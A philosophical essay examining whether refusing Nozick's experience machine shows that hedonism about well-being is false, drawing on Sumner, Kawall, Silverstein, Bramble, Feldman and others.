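# Whether Refusing the Experience Machine Shows Anything About Well-Being

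## The experience machine, hedonism and what well-being means

The experience machine is a thought experiment about what makes a life good. In *The Experience Machine*, a short section of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, the philosopher Robert Nozick (1974) described a device that would give people any experiences they desired, and asked whether they should plug into it for life. He expected readers to refuse, and most people surveyed about the case do. For decades, many philosophers thought this showed that hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself and only pain is bad, was false. If pleasure were all that counted, it would be hard to explain why anyone would turn down a lifetime of it.

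People sometimes turn things down for reasons that have nothing to do with their own benefit. A man may refuse a well-paid job because he thinks the firm is crooked, not because he thinks the salary would be bad for him. Whether refusing the experience machine is similar depends partly on how Nozick set up the case and partly on what one means by "well-being".

### Nozick's two versions

In the 1974 version, neuropsychologists stimulate a person's brain so that the person seems to be writing a great novel, making a friend or reading an interesting book. The person is floating in a tank with electrodes attached, but believes it is all really happening. Because people might not know which experiences to ask for, Nozick added companies that have researched a great many lives and offer a library to choose from. The person chooses two years of experiences at a time, coming out for ten minutes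 or ten hours to pick the next two. Summaries sometimes blur this. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* describes the 1974 offer as plugging in for two years, but Nozick asked about plugging in for a whole life, in two-year instalments.

The two-year instalments complicate the case, because some people dislike the thought of coming out each time to find that the friends and the novel were never real. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Dan Weijers, a philosopher who put the 1974 case to students, got refusals for this reason. A hedonist can easily accept that reason, since disappointment is unpleasant and hedonists count unpleasantness against well-being.

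Nozick returned to the machine in *The Examined Life* (1989) and dropped the compulsory breaks. People can program a day or a year, but he asks whether they would enter for the rest of their lives. They forget having entered, so knowing that the pleasures are artificial cannot spoil them, and an optional random device can add some uncertainty. This brings the choice much closer to one between a whole life in touch with reality and a whole life cut off from it.

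Both versions stipulate that everyone can plug in. In 1974 Nozick says that nobody therefore needs to stay out to serve others, and he tells readers to ignore the problem of who would service the machines if everyone went in. In 1989 friendly and trustworthy beings from another galaxy provide the machines. This also removes a reasonable suspicion about the business enterprises in the 1974 version, that the people running the tanks have hidden motives.

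Nozick asked whether plugging in would be the very best life, or tie for best, because nothing matters about a life except how it feels from the inside. He thought it irrelevant that many people would choose the machine over a life of torture. He set aside two related questions, whether anyone can know that they are not already in a machine and whether the machine's experiences amount to a real world of their own. He also cautioned readers who say they would plug in to check whether their first impulse was to refuse, and whether they changed their answer only because they already believed that experience is all that can matter.

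In 1974 Nozick suggested three reasons for refusing to plug in. The first is that people want to do certain things, not merely have the experience of doing them. The second is that they want to be a certain sort of person. He thought that someone who has spent years in the tank is no sort of person at all, neither brave nor kind nor witty, but an "indeterminate blob", and he called plugging in "a kind of suicide". The third is that many people hope for contact with something deeper than a world that human beings have made.

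Nozick then imagined further machines to make up for whatever the first one lacked. A transformation machine would turn people into whatever sort of person they wished to be, and a result machine would produce any result in the world that they would have produced themselves. He expected people to still be reluctant, and suggested that perhaps they want to live their own lives, in contact with reality.

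By 1989 the tentative thought had become Nozick's main answer. He supports it with a case that involves no machine. Critics and friends only pretend to admire a man's art, his apparently faithful partner has secret affairs, and his children detest him, but he never finds out and is happy throughout. Nozick observes that the man wants the admiration, fidelity and love to be real, and takes pleasure in them because he thinks they are. He adds that connection to reality is important whether or not anyone desires it, and that people desire it because it is important.

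Nozick does not ask in either text what is good *for* the person in the tank. In 1974 he asks what else can "matter to us", and he ends by saying that it is too early to conclude that only an animal's feelings restrict how humans may treat it. Someone would first have to work out what matters to people besides experience and show that it has no bearing on animals. In 1989 he argues against theorists who say that happiness is the only important thing about life. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nozick stipulates that only judgements about the person's own good are at stake. This reading seems generous to him. His stipulations remove one moral reason for staying out, the need to help others, but they do not exclude the feeling that life in a tank would be contemptible, cowardly, or a waste of a human being.

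### Good for the person, and good in other ways

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, the philosopher Wayne Sumner (1992) defines the concept at the center of the dispute. Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life is going for the person living it, rather than from some other standpoint. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry describes the same idea as what is "good for" a person. Philosophers also call it "prudential value", though the phrase has little to do with caution. Chris Heathwood, in *Happiness and Well-Being*, treats these terms as equivalent and also puts the question more plainly, for example by asking what directly makes a being better or worse off. "Directly" excludes things like losing one's savings, which makes one worse off only through the loss of what the money would have brought.

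A life can also be good in ways that are not, or not obviously, good for the person living it. Sumner distinguishes moral, aesthetic and perfectionist value from prudential value, which is how good the life is for that person. For example, if a schoolboy enjoys tormenting a classmate and suffers no consequences, his pleasure is morally bad but, as far as it goes, good for him.

A life can also have high moral value and low prudential value. A woman who nurses a bitter and ungrateful father for ten years may be leading an admirable life that goes badly for her. Aesthetic value depends on what a life is like to contemplate, as one might contemplate a play. A career in which each early triumph prepares the final ruin makes a superb biography, but its subject would probably have preferred a duller life. Perfectionist value is the value a life has by developing what is central or excellent in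 human nature. A chess prodigy who takes an extraordinary gift as far as it will go has a life with great perfectionist value, but if she is lonely and hates the game, she might have been better off in an ordinary job.

Not everybody would describe the prodigy this way. Philosophers in Aristotle's tradition tend to hold that being well off consists in developing one's nature, so on their view she gains something for herself however little she enjoys it. This is a disagreement about which things have prudential value, and people can have it only if they share the idea of a life being good for someone. Some writers also use "well-being" so broadly that it includes virtue and excellence by definition, in which case the schoolboy's afternoon may not benefit him at all. The narrower sense matters here because hedonism is a theory of well-being in that sense. Heathwood calls the broader concept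 "a good life" and treats having positive well-being as one way in which a life can be good.

### What the theories imply about plugging in

The standard classification, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has it, divides theories of well-being into hedonist theories, desire theories and objective list theories.

The word "hedonism" covers several doctrines. Sumner separates the psychological claim that people act only to get pleasure and avoid pain, the ethical claim that pleasure is the sole good and pain the sole evil, and the claim about welfare, that a person's life goes well just to the extent that the person finds it agreeable. Only the claim about welfare is at issue here. It covers more than bodily pleasure, since hedonists also count the enjoyment of music, work and company. They have disagreed about what all these pleasures have in common. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of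 utilitarianism, thought that they share a feeling tone that nobody can analyse further, while Henry Sidgwick, a later utilitarian, thought that they are all feelings that the person having them apprehends as desirable. On either account, as Sumner points out, people can tell by introspection alone whether they are having a pleasure, so a device that controls experience can deliver it. Hedonism therefore implies that plugging in is better for the person if the tank offers a better balance of pleasure over pain than the life outside.

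Hedonism is one of the mental state theories, which hold that only a person's mental states directly affect their well-being. On these theories, to use an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, winning a Nobel Prize improves the winner's life only through its effects on the winner's mind, such as pleasure. A simulated prize with the same mental effects would be exactly as good for the person. Not all mental state theories mention pleasure. One holds that people do well to the extent that they *believe* they are getting what they want. This theory also favours the machine, provided that the machine gives people more of that belief than ordinary life does.

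On a desire theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that her desires are fulfilled, and a desire is fulfilled only if the thing she wants really happens. Someone who wants to write a great novel and only seems to write one has not got what she wanted. Most people want to live in touch with reality, so the theory implies that the tank would be bad for them in this respect. For this reason, philosophers usually think the theory avoids Nozick's objection. But the theory also implies that the tank is the better life for the minority who do want to plug in. If all of a person's desires were about her own states of mind, a desire theory would give the same results as a mental state theory. Nozick did not adopt a desire theory, because he thought contact with reality was important even for people who don't want it.

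An objective list theory holds that several things, typically including knowledge and friendship, are good for a person whether or not the person wants or enjoys them. Someone in the tank has false beliefs about nearly everything around him and no friends there, only the experience of having them, so according to the theory he is missing a great deal. Entering the tank might still be better for him, because pleasure is usually on the list as well, and a huge gain in pleasure might outweigh the losses if the real life on offer were bleak enough.

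### What the refusal is a judgement about

Suppose a woman considers the 1989 machine, accepts all of Nozick's stipulations, and says no. She may be judging that life in the machine would be worse for her. Or she may be rejecting it all things considered, taking into account her duties, her pride, her sense of what is fitting for a human being, and anything else she cares about. She would say no in either case, so her answer alone doesn't show which judgement she made.

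Sumner noticed the ambiguity in the work of James Griffin, a philosopher who defended a desire theory. Griffin had written that he would prefer people's authentic reactions, even bitter ones, to a sweet imitation of love by skilled actors. His reason was that this would make for a better life for him to live, not that it would be morally better, aesthetically better or more noble. Sumner replied that calling a life better to live does not single out well-being, because a life with more moral, aesthetic or perfectionist value is also, in that respect, a better life to live. Someone could think that a life full of illusion is going very well for its subject and is still unworthy of a human being.

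Hedonism about well-being is compatible with that second kind of judgement, and an argument that Sumner finds in the classical utilitarians helps to show why. They held that individual welfare is the only thing desirable as an end, that welfare consists in happiness, and that happiness consists in pleasure and the absence of pain. They concluded that pleasure is the only thing desirable as an end. If the woman is being sensible in refusing the machine, and isn't refusing for the sake of anybody's pleasure, her own included, then something besides pleasure is desirable as an end and the conclusion is false.

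At least one premise must be false, but refusing the machine doesn't show which. One can reject the claim that welfare consists only of pleasure, as most readers of Nozick did, or reject the first premise and say that people reasonably want some things that aren't part of anyone's welfare, such as knowing the truth or amounting to something. The second option is compatible with everything the utilitarians said about what welfare is.

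A hedonist can refuse the machine without contradiction. She can believe that she would be better off inside and still refuse because she would despise herself for going. Hedonism is a claim about what is good for her, and her refusal would count against it only if it also claimed that she should care about nothing else. But she has to give up the broader doctrine, which Bentham and Mill both held, that pleasure is the only thing of value. She also has to regard her refusal as a real loss to herself, accepted for the sake of something else, and a person who thinks that she would be *worse off* in the machine will not see her refusal that way.

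Sumner raised this defense of hedonism but rejected it. People who discover that others have deceived them about their achievements, or about how their friends feel, are hurt and angry, and he could see no explanation except that it mattered to them how things actually were. He thought this preference bears directly on how well their lives are going for them. His argument also assumes that a theory of welfare must be faithful to the full range of a person's concerns. A hedonist who thinks that people care about many things besides their own good need not accept this assumption.

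## What a refusal to plug in proves by itself

People who use the experience machine against hedonism often start from the fact that most people would not plug in. In *The Experience Machine and Mental State Theories of Wellbeing*, Kawall (1999) spelled out how they get from there to a conclusion about well-being. He thought Nozick, Griffin and the political philosopher Will Kymlicka all reasoned this way, although none stated the argument so explicitly.

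1. People would not abandon their commitments and values even to get better mental states, as their reaction to the machine shows.
2. So people value more than their own mental states.
3. So there is more to people's well-being than their mental states.

Kawall grants that people value more than their mental states, but he denies that anything about well-being follows from this. He also doubts that the machine has much to do with why people refuse.

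### Turning down a happier life in the real world

Kawall imagines an offer of an extremely happy and productive life that would also bring more happiness to other people. To accept, a person must leave home, family and friends and never see them again. He expects most people to refuse. The person's work in the new life would be real, and they would not be in a tank or have false beliefs about what is happening. So people who refuse Nozick's machine may be refusing to abandon the life they have, and they might do that whatever the alternative was.

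This makes refusals awkward evidence against any theory of well-being. Kawall thinks that people would also turn down a life of great accomplishments if it meant giving up their present commitments. Someone who holds that well-being consists in accomplishment would be unlikely to abandon the theory for that reason. He would say that people love their families, and that love can outweigh a person's own advantage. A hedonist can give the same explanation for refusals to plug in.

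Kawall thinks people can judge a life without having tried it. John Stuart Mill wanted people to compare two experiences only after having had both, but Kawall thinks this asks too much. A man who has never been shot can sensibly prefer a fine whiskey to a bullet because he knows enough about guns and pain. Kawall therefore treats refusing the bullet and refusing the machine as reasonable preferences, and his defence of mental state theories does not assume that people who refuse the machine are confused.

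Kawall did not test his prediction about the offer, though it seems likely to be right. A critic can also point out that a person would lose her real friends by accepting either offer. He accepts that a mental state theorist still has to explain how commitments that people would never willingly give up bear on their well-being.

### The stamp collector and the soldier

Griffin complained that mental state theories distort what people value, because someone who wants to accomplish something does not merely want a sense of accomplishment. Kymlicka made the same complaint about writing poetry and falling in love. Kawall answers that a mental state theorist can agree that people want to do these things for their own sake and still hold that doing them benefits people only through the effects on their minds.

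His example is a stamp collector who values the stamps themselves, wants to complete his collection and is delighted to find a rare Penny Black. But collecting may be good for him only because of the pleasure he takes in rare finds, the patience he develops and the goals it gives him. On this view, if the Penny Black is a forgery and nobody ever notices, the collector is no worse off, even though he didn't get what he wanted.

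Kawall counts character traits such as patience among a person's mental states, so he defends a broader group of theories than hedonism. A hedonist would have to add that patience benefits the collector only to the extent that it makes his life more pleasant.

People also value some things enough to give up their own well-being for them. Kawall's example is a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his comrades. We would naturally say that the soldier gives up his own well-being for theirs, and we wouldn't infer from his choice that it was good for him. Kawall thinks that refusing the machine can be a choice of this kind. On this view, if Griffin had to choose between genuine relationships and a pleasant deception, he would give up some of his own well-being for the relationships.

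Kawall considers the objection that the soldier got what he valued, and so gained something despite dying. He suggests that people admire the soldier's courage and integrity, which are mental traits, and that they also imagine the guilt he would have felt for the rest of his life if he had not jumped. But if the guilt would have made his life worse for him than dying, then jumping was no sacrifice, and Kawall needs it to be one. His better reply is that people admire the soldier precisely because he gave something up. If acting on a commitment always benefited the person who had it, the soldier would merely have been prudent.

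The strength of this argument depends on whether what is good for a person can differ from what he cares about most, and philosophers dispute that in many contexts besides the machine. Even if Kawall is right about the soldier, he has shown only that a person can sensibly choose what is worse for him, not that people who refuse the machine are doing so.

### Two meanings of "matters"

Silverstein's *In Defense of Happiness* (2000) finds the same gap in the argument and suggests that readers miss it because "matter" is ambiguous. Nozick sometimes asks whether people care about anything besides their inner feelings, and sometimes whether only their inner feelings matter to them. If a woman says it matters to her whether it rains today, she probably means she has hopes that depend on the weather. If she says philosophy is all that matters in life, she may mean that a person's life goes well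 only through philosophy.

Silverstein takes Nozick's argument in *The Examined Life* to begin with the claim that people care about more than how their lives feel from the inside. Nozick then says that how a life feels is not all that matters about it, and concludes that there is more to a good life than feeling happy. The second claim follows from the first if "matters" means that people care about something, and the conclusion follows from the second claim if "matters" means that something is good for the person. But the argument needs a single meaning that makes both steps work, and neither meaning does.

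A woman hopes that it will stay dry for her brother's wedding on the other side of the world, though she will never hear how it went. The weather there matters to her, but people who agree about that can still disagree about whether she is worse off if it rains.

Rivera-López (1998), in *What Does Nozick's Experience Machine Argument Really Prove?*, makes a similar point with a community that worships a stone totem and has to emigrate without it. If asked, the members will say that they want the totem to survive, not just to avoid hearing of its destruction, and a promise that nobody will ever tell them would not comfort them. A mental state theorist can accept all this and still hold that they are no worse off if someone smashes the totem and they never find out. Many people will find that hard to believe, but they disagree with the theorist about what harms the community, not about what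 its members want.

Rivera-López also compares two worlds that the people in them do not choose. In one, everybody is in a perfect machine and never finds out, and in the other, nobody is. He concedes that a mental state theorist has to prefer the first world, but he thinks this has no practical consequences, because nobody is an all-powerful and perfectly informed outsider who could choose between worlds. This is a weak defence, because a theory of what is good for people can be wrong about cases that no one will ever have to decide.

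### The same refusal on two views of well-being

Suppose a woman gives each life she could choose two scores, one for how good it would be for her and one for everything else she cares about, such as her duties and her self-respect. She then picks the life with the higher total. The scores are only an illustration, since nobody has measured anything like them and real people may not add up their concerns this way.

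| If this view is true | Life | Her well-being | Her other concerns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Machine | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Hedonism | Real life | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| A rival view | Machine | 50 | 10 | 60 |
| A rival view | Real life | 80 | 40 | 120 |

If hedonism is true, the machine is 30 points better for her, but she would lose 50 points' worth of other things by going in, so she refuses. If the rival view is true, the machine is 30 points worse for her and she would lose other things as well, so she also refuses. Her refusal alone therefore doesn't show which pair of rows describes her. We would also need to know her well-being scores, which hedonists and their rivals disagree about.

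The refusal could still be weak evidence against hedonism for someone who does not know how strong her other concerns are. Suppose those concerns favor real life over the machine by 10, 20, 40 or 50 points, each equally likely, and the differences in well-being stay as they are in the table. She refuses in all four cases on the rival view, but in only two on hedonism, because her other concerns must then outweigh a 30-point gain in well-being. Someone who began by thinking the two views equally likely should therefore think the rival view twice as likely as hedonism after hearing that she refused. But if people's other concerns are nearly always strong enough to keep them out of the machine, he should expect a refusal on either view and learns almost nothing from it.

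### Premises that could close the gap

A critic of hedonism can repair the argument by adding a premise that connects what people want with what is good for them. The simplest such premise is the desire theory, on which plugging in would be bad for most people because they want to stay out.

Silverstein points out that philosophers who use the machine against hedonism mostly reject this premise themselves. Griffin, for instance, thought it depressingly common for people to fulfil their strongest desires and end up no better off, or even worse off. The premise also can't help persuade a hedonist, because anyone who accepts it has already rejected hedonism.

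*The Desire Machine*, a paper about a variation on Nozick's device, presents a counterexample to the premise. Neuroscientists operate on a person so that she wants everything that actually happens, and then send her back into the real world. Since the world really is as she wants it, a simple desire theory implies that the operation was very good for her. But she also loses all motive to change anything and sinks into lethargy.

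A desire theorist might reply that it would be irrational for her to have the operation, because the new desires don't grow coherently out of the old ones. *The Desire Machine* argues that this gives her only a reason not to go in, and doesn't make her any worse off inside. Nozick's machine raises the same difficulty. The paper's solution is to give more weight to desires for things that are worth wanting, but then what is good for people no longer depends only on what they want.

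A more cautious critic could treat desires as evidence of what is good for people. Not every desire is good evidence, so Silverstein considers desires that nearly everyone has. Nearly everyone wants wealth, yet some people live well without it. The critic can answer that people want money only for what it brings, and restrict the premise to things that nearly everyone wants for their own sake, which presumably include contact with reality.

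To test this version, Silverstein imagines that tobacco companies add a chemical to cigarettes that makes them extremely addictive. Soon most people in the world want to smoke for its own sake, since they get no pleasure from it and don't understand the craving. They neglect everything else and are unhappy, yet they turn down a proven cure from the American Cancer Society that would free them to pursue other things, including their own happiness. If desires that nearly everyone has for their own sake were a sure guide to what is good for people, smoking would be the only thing good for anyone in the imagined world.

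The case works against the claim Silverstein is attacking, that such desires are conclusive evidence. It is weaker against the claim that they are fairly good evidence. A chemical produced the smokers' craving, and they have no idea why they have it. People who want contact with reality can usually say something about why, and many still want it after thinking it over. A critic might therefore count only the desires that people keep after careful reflection. But then the evidence against hedonism comes from what people conclude when they reflect, in particular whether they conclude that reality is good *for them*, and their refusal does not show that.

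The remaining option is to ask why people want contact with reality at all. *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) sets out an argument along these lines. By stipulation, life in the machine offers much better experiences, yet the vast majority of reasonable people still report preferring reality, even when told to ignore their responsibilities to others. The best explanation is that reality matters intrinsically to them. To reach a conclusion about well-being, a critic must also infer, again as the best explanation, that reality matters to people because it is good for them.

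This premise is more modest than the others, because the critic can accept that people sometimes want things that do them no good. She only has to show that her explanation is better than the alternatives. One alternative is that people value reality for moral or aesthetic reasons, or because they think a life of illusion is unworthy of them. Silverstein offers another, based on the work of the philosophers Richard Brandt and Peter Railton.

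On this account, a desire gets stronger when acting on it brings happiness and weaker when acting on it brings unhappiness. Someone may begin studying philosophy because he enjoys it, come to want it for its own sake, and continue for a while after the enjoyment has gone. Silverstein adds Henry Sidgwick's observation that people who aim only at their own happiness tend not to find it. So over time people come to want friendship and other things more than happiness.

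The same process teaches people to care about reality. They find again and again that deception ends in suffering, and eventually they want to avoid it even when it would do them no harm. This habit serves them well in ordinary life. Nozick's machine is unusual because its deception is permanent and pleasant, but people recoil from it out of the same habit. Silverstein thinks that a hedonist can therefore explain the refusal. He admits that tracing all desires to happiness in this way is controversial, but says it is enough for his purposes if much of the story is true.

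I think this account leaves out an important reason why deception hurts. Sometimes it hurts because of its consequences, as when a swindler's victim loses his savings. But a man who learns that his late wife never loved him may suffer badly although nothing else in his life changes. If he suffers because he already cared whether the love was real, he cannot have learned to care from that suffering. Silverstein could reply that the man learned to care from earlier deceptions with worse consequences. That may be so, but establishing it would take psychological evidence about how people develop.

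More boldly, Silverstein thinks that if every desire traces back to happiness, this would be a mysterious coincidence unless happiness were the only thing good for a person in itself. Lin (2015), in *How to Use the Experience Machine*, denies that the psychological story would support hedonism even if it were true. He compares it with the idea that people have their values because those values helped their ancestors reproduce. That would not make the judgement that reproducing is good any more reliable than their other value judgements. Lin's comparison seems right. A critic still has to deal with Silverstein's rival explanation, but where a desire came from does not settle what is good for the person who has it.

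### Whether Nozick argued from choice

All of this may be irrelevant if Nozick never meant to infer anything from the refusal. In *The Examined Life* he says that his objection to the machine is not that it fails to give people what they desire, since that objection would make getting what one desires the main standard.

Bramble's *The Experience Machine* (2016) uses this passage to reconstruct the objection without any premise about choice: plugging in would not be best for a person, hedonism entails that it would be, and therefore hedonism is false. On Bramble's reading, Nozick does not argue for the first premise but assumes that most readers will find it intuitive. Bramble notes that even some philosophers sympathetic to hedonism find it intuitive.

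According to Bramble, Nozick's question about whether people would plug in is an "intuition pump", a way of getting people to notice a judgement they are already inclined to make. Imagining the choice makes it vivid to someone that plugging in would not be in a normal person's interests. She can then forget about the choice and ask directly whether plugging in would be best for her, for someone she loves or for a stranger, assuming that the machine never breaks down and nobody tampers with it. Bramble says that most people who ask themselves this answer no, though he doesn't cite a survey.

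If he is right, the gap that Kawall and Silverstein found is not in Nozick's argument. It also doesn't matter much if people refuse partly out of squeamishness about electrodes, because the objection no longer rests on the refusal. But squeamishness might also affect what people think would be best for someone, a possibility that Bramble recognises and treats as a separate and more serious criticism.

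Fred Feldman reads the 1974 text very differently in *What We Learn from the Experience Machine* (2011). He observes that Nozick never mentions welfare, well-being or value there, and writes instead about what matters to people, what is important to them, what they desire and what they would choose. When Nozick says that by imagining the machine "we learn that something matters to us in addition to experience", Feldman takes this to be a psychological claim about what people value. He says of a reading much like Bramble's, in a remark that Bramble quotes, "Possibly an interesting argument; definitely not in the text."

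Feldman allows that Nozick's later writings point towards the other reading, and that by "matters to us" Nozick might have meant "is good for us". Bramble replies that it is more charitable to credit Nozick with an interesting argument than with the bad ones he would be making on Feldman's alternative readings. Charity is a reasonable guide when a text is unclear, but it cannot show that Nozick had well-being in mind in 1974.

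The 1989 text helps Bramble more, because Nozick asks there which life would be best, but it doesn't settle the matter either. Bramble's premise is that plugging in would not be best *for one*, and Nozick doesn't include the words "for one" even here.

If Feldman is right about the 1974 passage, a critic who relies on it has only a fact about what people value. To reach a conclusion about well-being, she has to defend one of the premises connecting the two. The most promising is that people want contact with reality because it is good for them. To defend it, she has to compare that explanation with Silverstein's and with the possibility that people value reality for reasons other than their own good.

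A critic who follows Bramble doesn't have to connect choice with well-being, but she has to defend both the judgement that plugging in would not be best for someone and the claim that hedonists are committed to denying it. Feldman, himself a hedonist, has proposed a version of the theory on which pleasure adds more to a person's well-being when it is taken in something true. On that version, life in the machine might well be worse, though Lin notes that other philosophers doubt whether the theory is really hedonism. A more orthodox hedonist could say that a machine can't supply certain pleasures, such as those of love and friendship. Bramble answers that this reply works only if those pleasures are so valuable that no amount of the others could make up for losing them.

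She may also have to give up desire theories, because they imply that the tank is better for the minority who want to plug in. Bramble thinks most people feel that this minority is making a mistake and would be missing something whether or not they want it. He concludes that the machine is a problem for both hedonism and desire theories. A desire theorist can reply that it is condescending to tell people they are wrong about this.

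The judgement also has to be about well-being. If a father of three wants to plug in, a friend may feel strongly that he shouldn't, but some of that feeling may be about the children. Bramble reports that most commentators think we can set such concerns aside and judge only what would be best for the person, though he admits the question is "hardly resolved".

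## Moral, aesthetic and perfectionist reasons for refusing

A friend who thinks a father of three should stay out of the machine may be thinking of his children. People could also refuse the machine, or think it a bad choice, for other reasons unrelated to their own good. If such reasons explain the usual response to the machine, that response is not evidence against hedonism.

Peter Railton described the general idea in *Naturalism and Prescriptivity* (1989). He distinguished things that are important to a person because they make her life go well from things that are important to her because they give her life some other kind of value. Silverstein used this distinction to defend hedonism in the "Other Values" section of his paper. Railton thought the argument strong but did not adopt it, since he held a form of desire theory. According to Silverstein, Jeffrey Goldsworthy made a similar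 argument in *Well-Being and Value* (1992), using the distinction between what is good for a person and what is good "simpliciter", meaning good overall.

These writers tend to mention several concerns together, but they would keep people out of the machine in different ways.

| Reason for refusing | Who raises it | How it could keep someone out |
|---|---|---|
| Duties to particular people | Silverstein, Bramble | A man owes his sister money and has promised to look after their mother. |
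| The wish to contribute to the world | Silverstein, Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy | A doctor wants to save patients, not just to have the experience of saving them. |
| Disapproval of self-indulgence | Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy | A woman thinks it would be selfish and lazy to choose a lifetime of arranged pleasure. |
| Finding the life ugly or unadmirable | Silverstein | A biographer thinks that nobody could admire a life spent floating in a tank. |
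| Finding the life unworthy of a human being | Sumner, Silverstein | A carpenter thinks that people are made for work and company, and that the tank offers neither. |

Everyone in the table could accept hedonism and still refuse the machine. A hedonist needs to know whether real people refuse for reasons like these. One way to find out is to change the case so that one of the reasons no longer applies and see whether people still object.

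### Letting everyone else plug in

Nozick tried to rule out moral reasons for refusing by letting everyone else plug in too. Silverstein thinks this works. He argues that once everyone is on a machine, the obligation to help others is irrelevant, and if hedonism is correct, we could give them nothing that the machines don't already provide. He concludes that people who still refuse must have some other reason.

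Silverstein concedes more here than a hedonist has to. Nozick says that other people have the option of plugging in, not that they take it. If most of them refuse, as most people say they would, the doctor still has patients to treat outside the machine. Silverstein's argument also depends on hedonism being true, but people act on what they believe. The doctor may think that her patients would be worse off in the machine than in a hospital bed, and refuse to plug in for their sake.

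Even a convinced hedonist can recognise duties that have nothing to do with making people happier. The man in the table may think he should repay his sister whether or not the money would cheer her up. Her chance to plug in doesn't cancel the debt or release him from his promise about their mother. Nozick's stipulation that others can plug in too addresses a general duty to help, but it mostly doesn't affect duties to particular people.

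Removing those as well would mean imagining someone with no debts, promises or dependants, whose friends would not miss her. But such a person has less to enjoy in the real world, and perhaps no close friends. If people thought she should plug in, a hedonist could say that duties had been holding other people back, but a critic could reply that she had no real friendships to lose.

The wish to contribute to the world is easier to isolate, because Nozick's result machine can satisfy it. Suppose the machine ensures that the doctor's patients recover exactly as they would have under her care. If she only wanted them to get well, she no longer has a reason to refuse. Nozick still expected people to be reluctant to plug in.

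A hedonist can reply that the doctor wants to save the patients herself, but it is much less clear that this wish has nothing to do with her own good. Griffin's encyclopedia entry *Happiness* (1998) lists accomplishment, knowledge and personal relations among the things that enhance a person's life. Brad Hooker's *The Elements of Well-Being* also counts achievement as part of well-being, although it leaves out living a morally good life and appreciating beauty. On either list, a doctor who gives up her work for the tank loses something that was good for her.

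Griffin agrees that people can want things for the world that do not benefit them. He wants the people of the twenty-fifth century to flourish, but denies that their flourishing will make his own life better. Such a wish is a clear example of a non-prudential reason, and the result machine would satisfy it. The machine would not satisfy the wish to be the person who does the work, and hedonists and their critics disagree about whether that wish is non-prudential.

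### Whether people can set morality aside

All of this assumes that people take into account the stipulations they read. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that they do. It compares them with jurors in a sexual violence case who are told that the accused was mentally incapacitated and instructed to suspend their moral judgement of him. The jurors may accept the instruction but be unable to follow it. Some survey participants have in fact cited their responsibilities to others as a reason for not plugging in.

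The comparison shows that telling people to ignore something may not be enough. It doesn't show how often they fail, or whether those who fail would have answered differently had they succeeded. Jurors, unlike Nozick's readers, also have a real victim in front of them. A reader who mentions her responsibilities may also have other reasons for refusing, such as believing that the machine would be bad for her.

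The article adds that even hedonistic utilitarians, who think that everyone should bring about as much happiness as possible, would usually refuse. Someone who stays out might persuade two other people to plug in, and two blissful lives contain more happiness than one. She should therefore plug in only if everyone else is already inside and she has no obligations to future generations. She could persuade the two others and then follow them in, so the argument may only give her a reason to wait. Still, she would be refusing while fully accepting hedonism and agreeing that the machine would be best for her.

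### Taking away the choice

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also says that common-sense morality condemns plugging in as self-indulgent. Nozick's stipulation that everyone can plug in weakens this objection a little. People often object to self-indulgence because it harms others, as when a man spends the rent money on drink, and if everyone can plug in there may be nobody left to harm. But many people also disapprove of idleness and excess that harm nobody, just as somebody who despises a life of drinking would still despise it if drinks were free for everyone.

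This kind of disapproval is directed at the person who chooses the machine, so taking away the choice removes it. A man who is plugged in while asleep, without his knowledge, has done nothing self-indulgent. Bramble mentions this case while answering a different objection, that the machine would in effect kill its users by erasing their memory of having entered. He says that being plugged in without knowing it would still seem not to be best for a person.

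If most people agree with him, disapproval of a self-indulgent choice can't be the whole explanation. But in the new case, whoever plugged the man in has wronged him, and people may be reacting to that. It would be better to suppose that it happened by accident, for example because the friendly beings from another galaxy mixed up two names, and that nobody is to blame. People who still think that things have gone badly for the man are not reacting to his greed or to anyone's cruelty.

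### Ugly lives and unworthy lives

Silverstein thinks aesthetic and perfectionist concerns are much harder to remove from the thought experiment than moral ones. Most people find nothing attractive or admirable about life on the machine, and on most accounts of human nature, such a life leaves that nature undeveloped. He cites Marx, who thought humans are by nature productive and social, so the most perfect life includes both labour and company. Silverstein says nobody can alter the case to rule these concerns out, because people's judgements about them are so intertwined with their judgements about well-being that they may be unable to tell the two apart.

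On ugliness, he is right that redesigning the tank would not help much. People presumably fail to admire the woman's life because she believes she is climbing mountains while she is lying still, and any version of the machine will have that feature. But there are other ways to find out how much this lack of admiration influences people's judgments. Suppose a man inherits some money and spends fifty contented years watching television. Few people would find his life admirable. If they still think his life went well for him but the woman's did not go well for her, they must see something wrong with hers besides its being unadmirable. If they say that both lives went badly, the hedonist has better grounds for suspicion, since these people can't care only about contact with reality.

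Whether the machine is unworthy of a human being depends on what human beings are like. Silverstein mentions in a note that the philosopher Thomas Hurka, who wrote a book on perfectionism, thinks that on some accounts of human nature life on the machine does not lack perfectionist value. Aristotle's account may be one of them, since it holds that human nature consists in rational activity, and a woman on the machine can really work out a proof even if the blackboard is an illusion.

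Bramble suggests that the machine could improve the options a person seems to have and leave her to choose among them, so that she would still exercise a kind of free will. He proposes this to show that the machine could supply the pleasures of acting freely, but she would also deliberate and make up her own mind, as Aristotelians think human beings should.

Hurka prefers a more demanding version of perfectionism. This design would not satisfy Marx, because the woman still makes nothing and has nobody to talk to. Nozick, also troubled by the loneliness, wondered whether it is worse that other people do not share one's illusion or that one is cut off from the world they share. One could connect the tanks so that people meet inside and become friends.

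Connecting the tanks makes life inside more worthy of a human being, but it also makes the friends real, which restores some of the contact with reality that Nozick thought was missing. If people objected much less to the connected tanks, a hedonist could say that they had found the original unworthy, and a critic could say that real friendship is good for people. The features that would make life in the tank more worthy are often the same ones that a critic thinks would make it better for the person. I think this is a better reason for accepting Silverstein's claim than the difficulty of telling one's own judgements apart.

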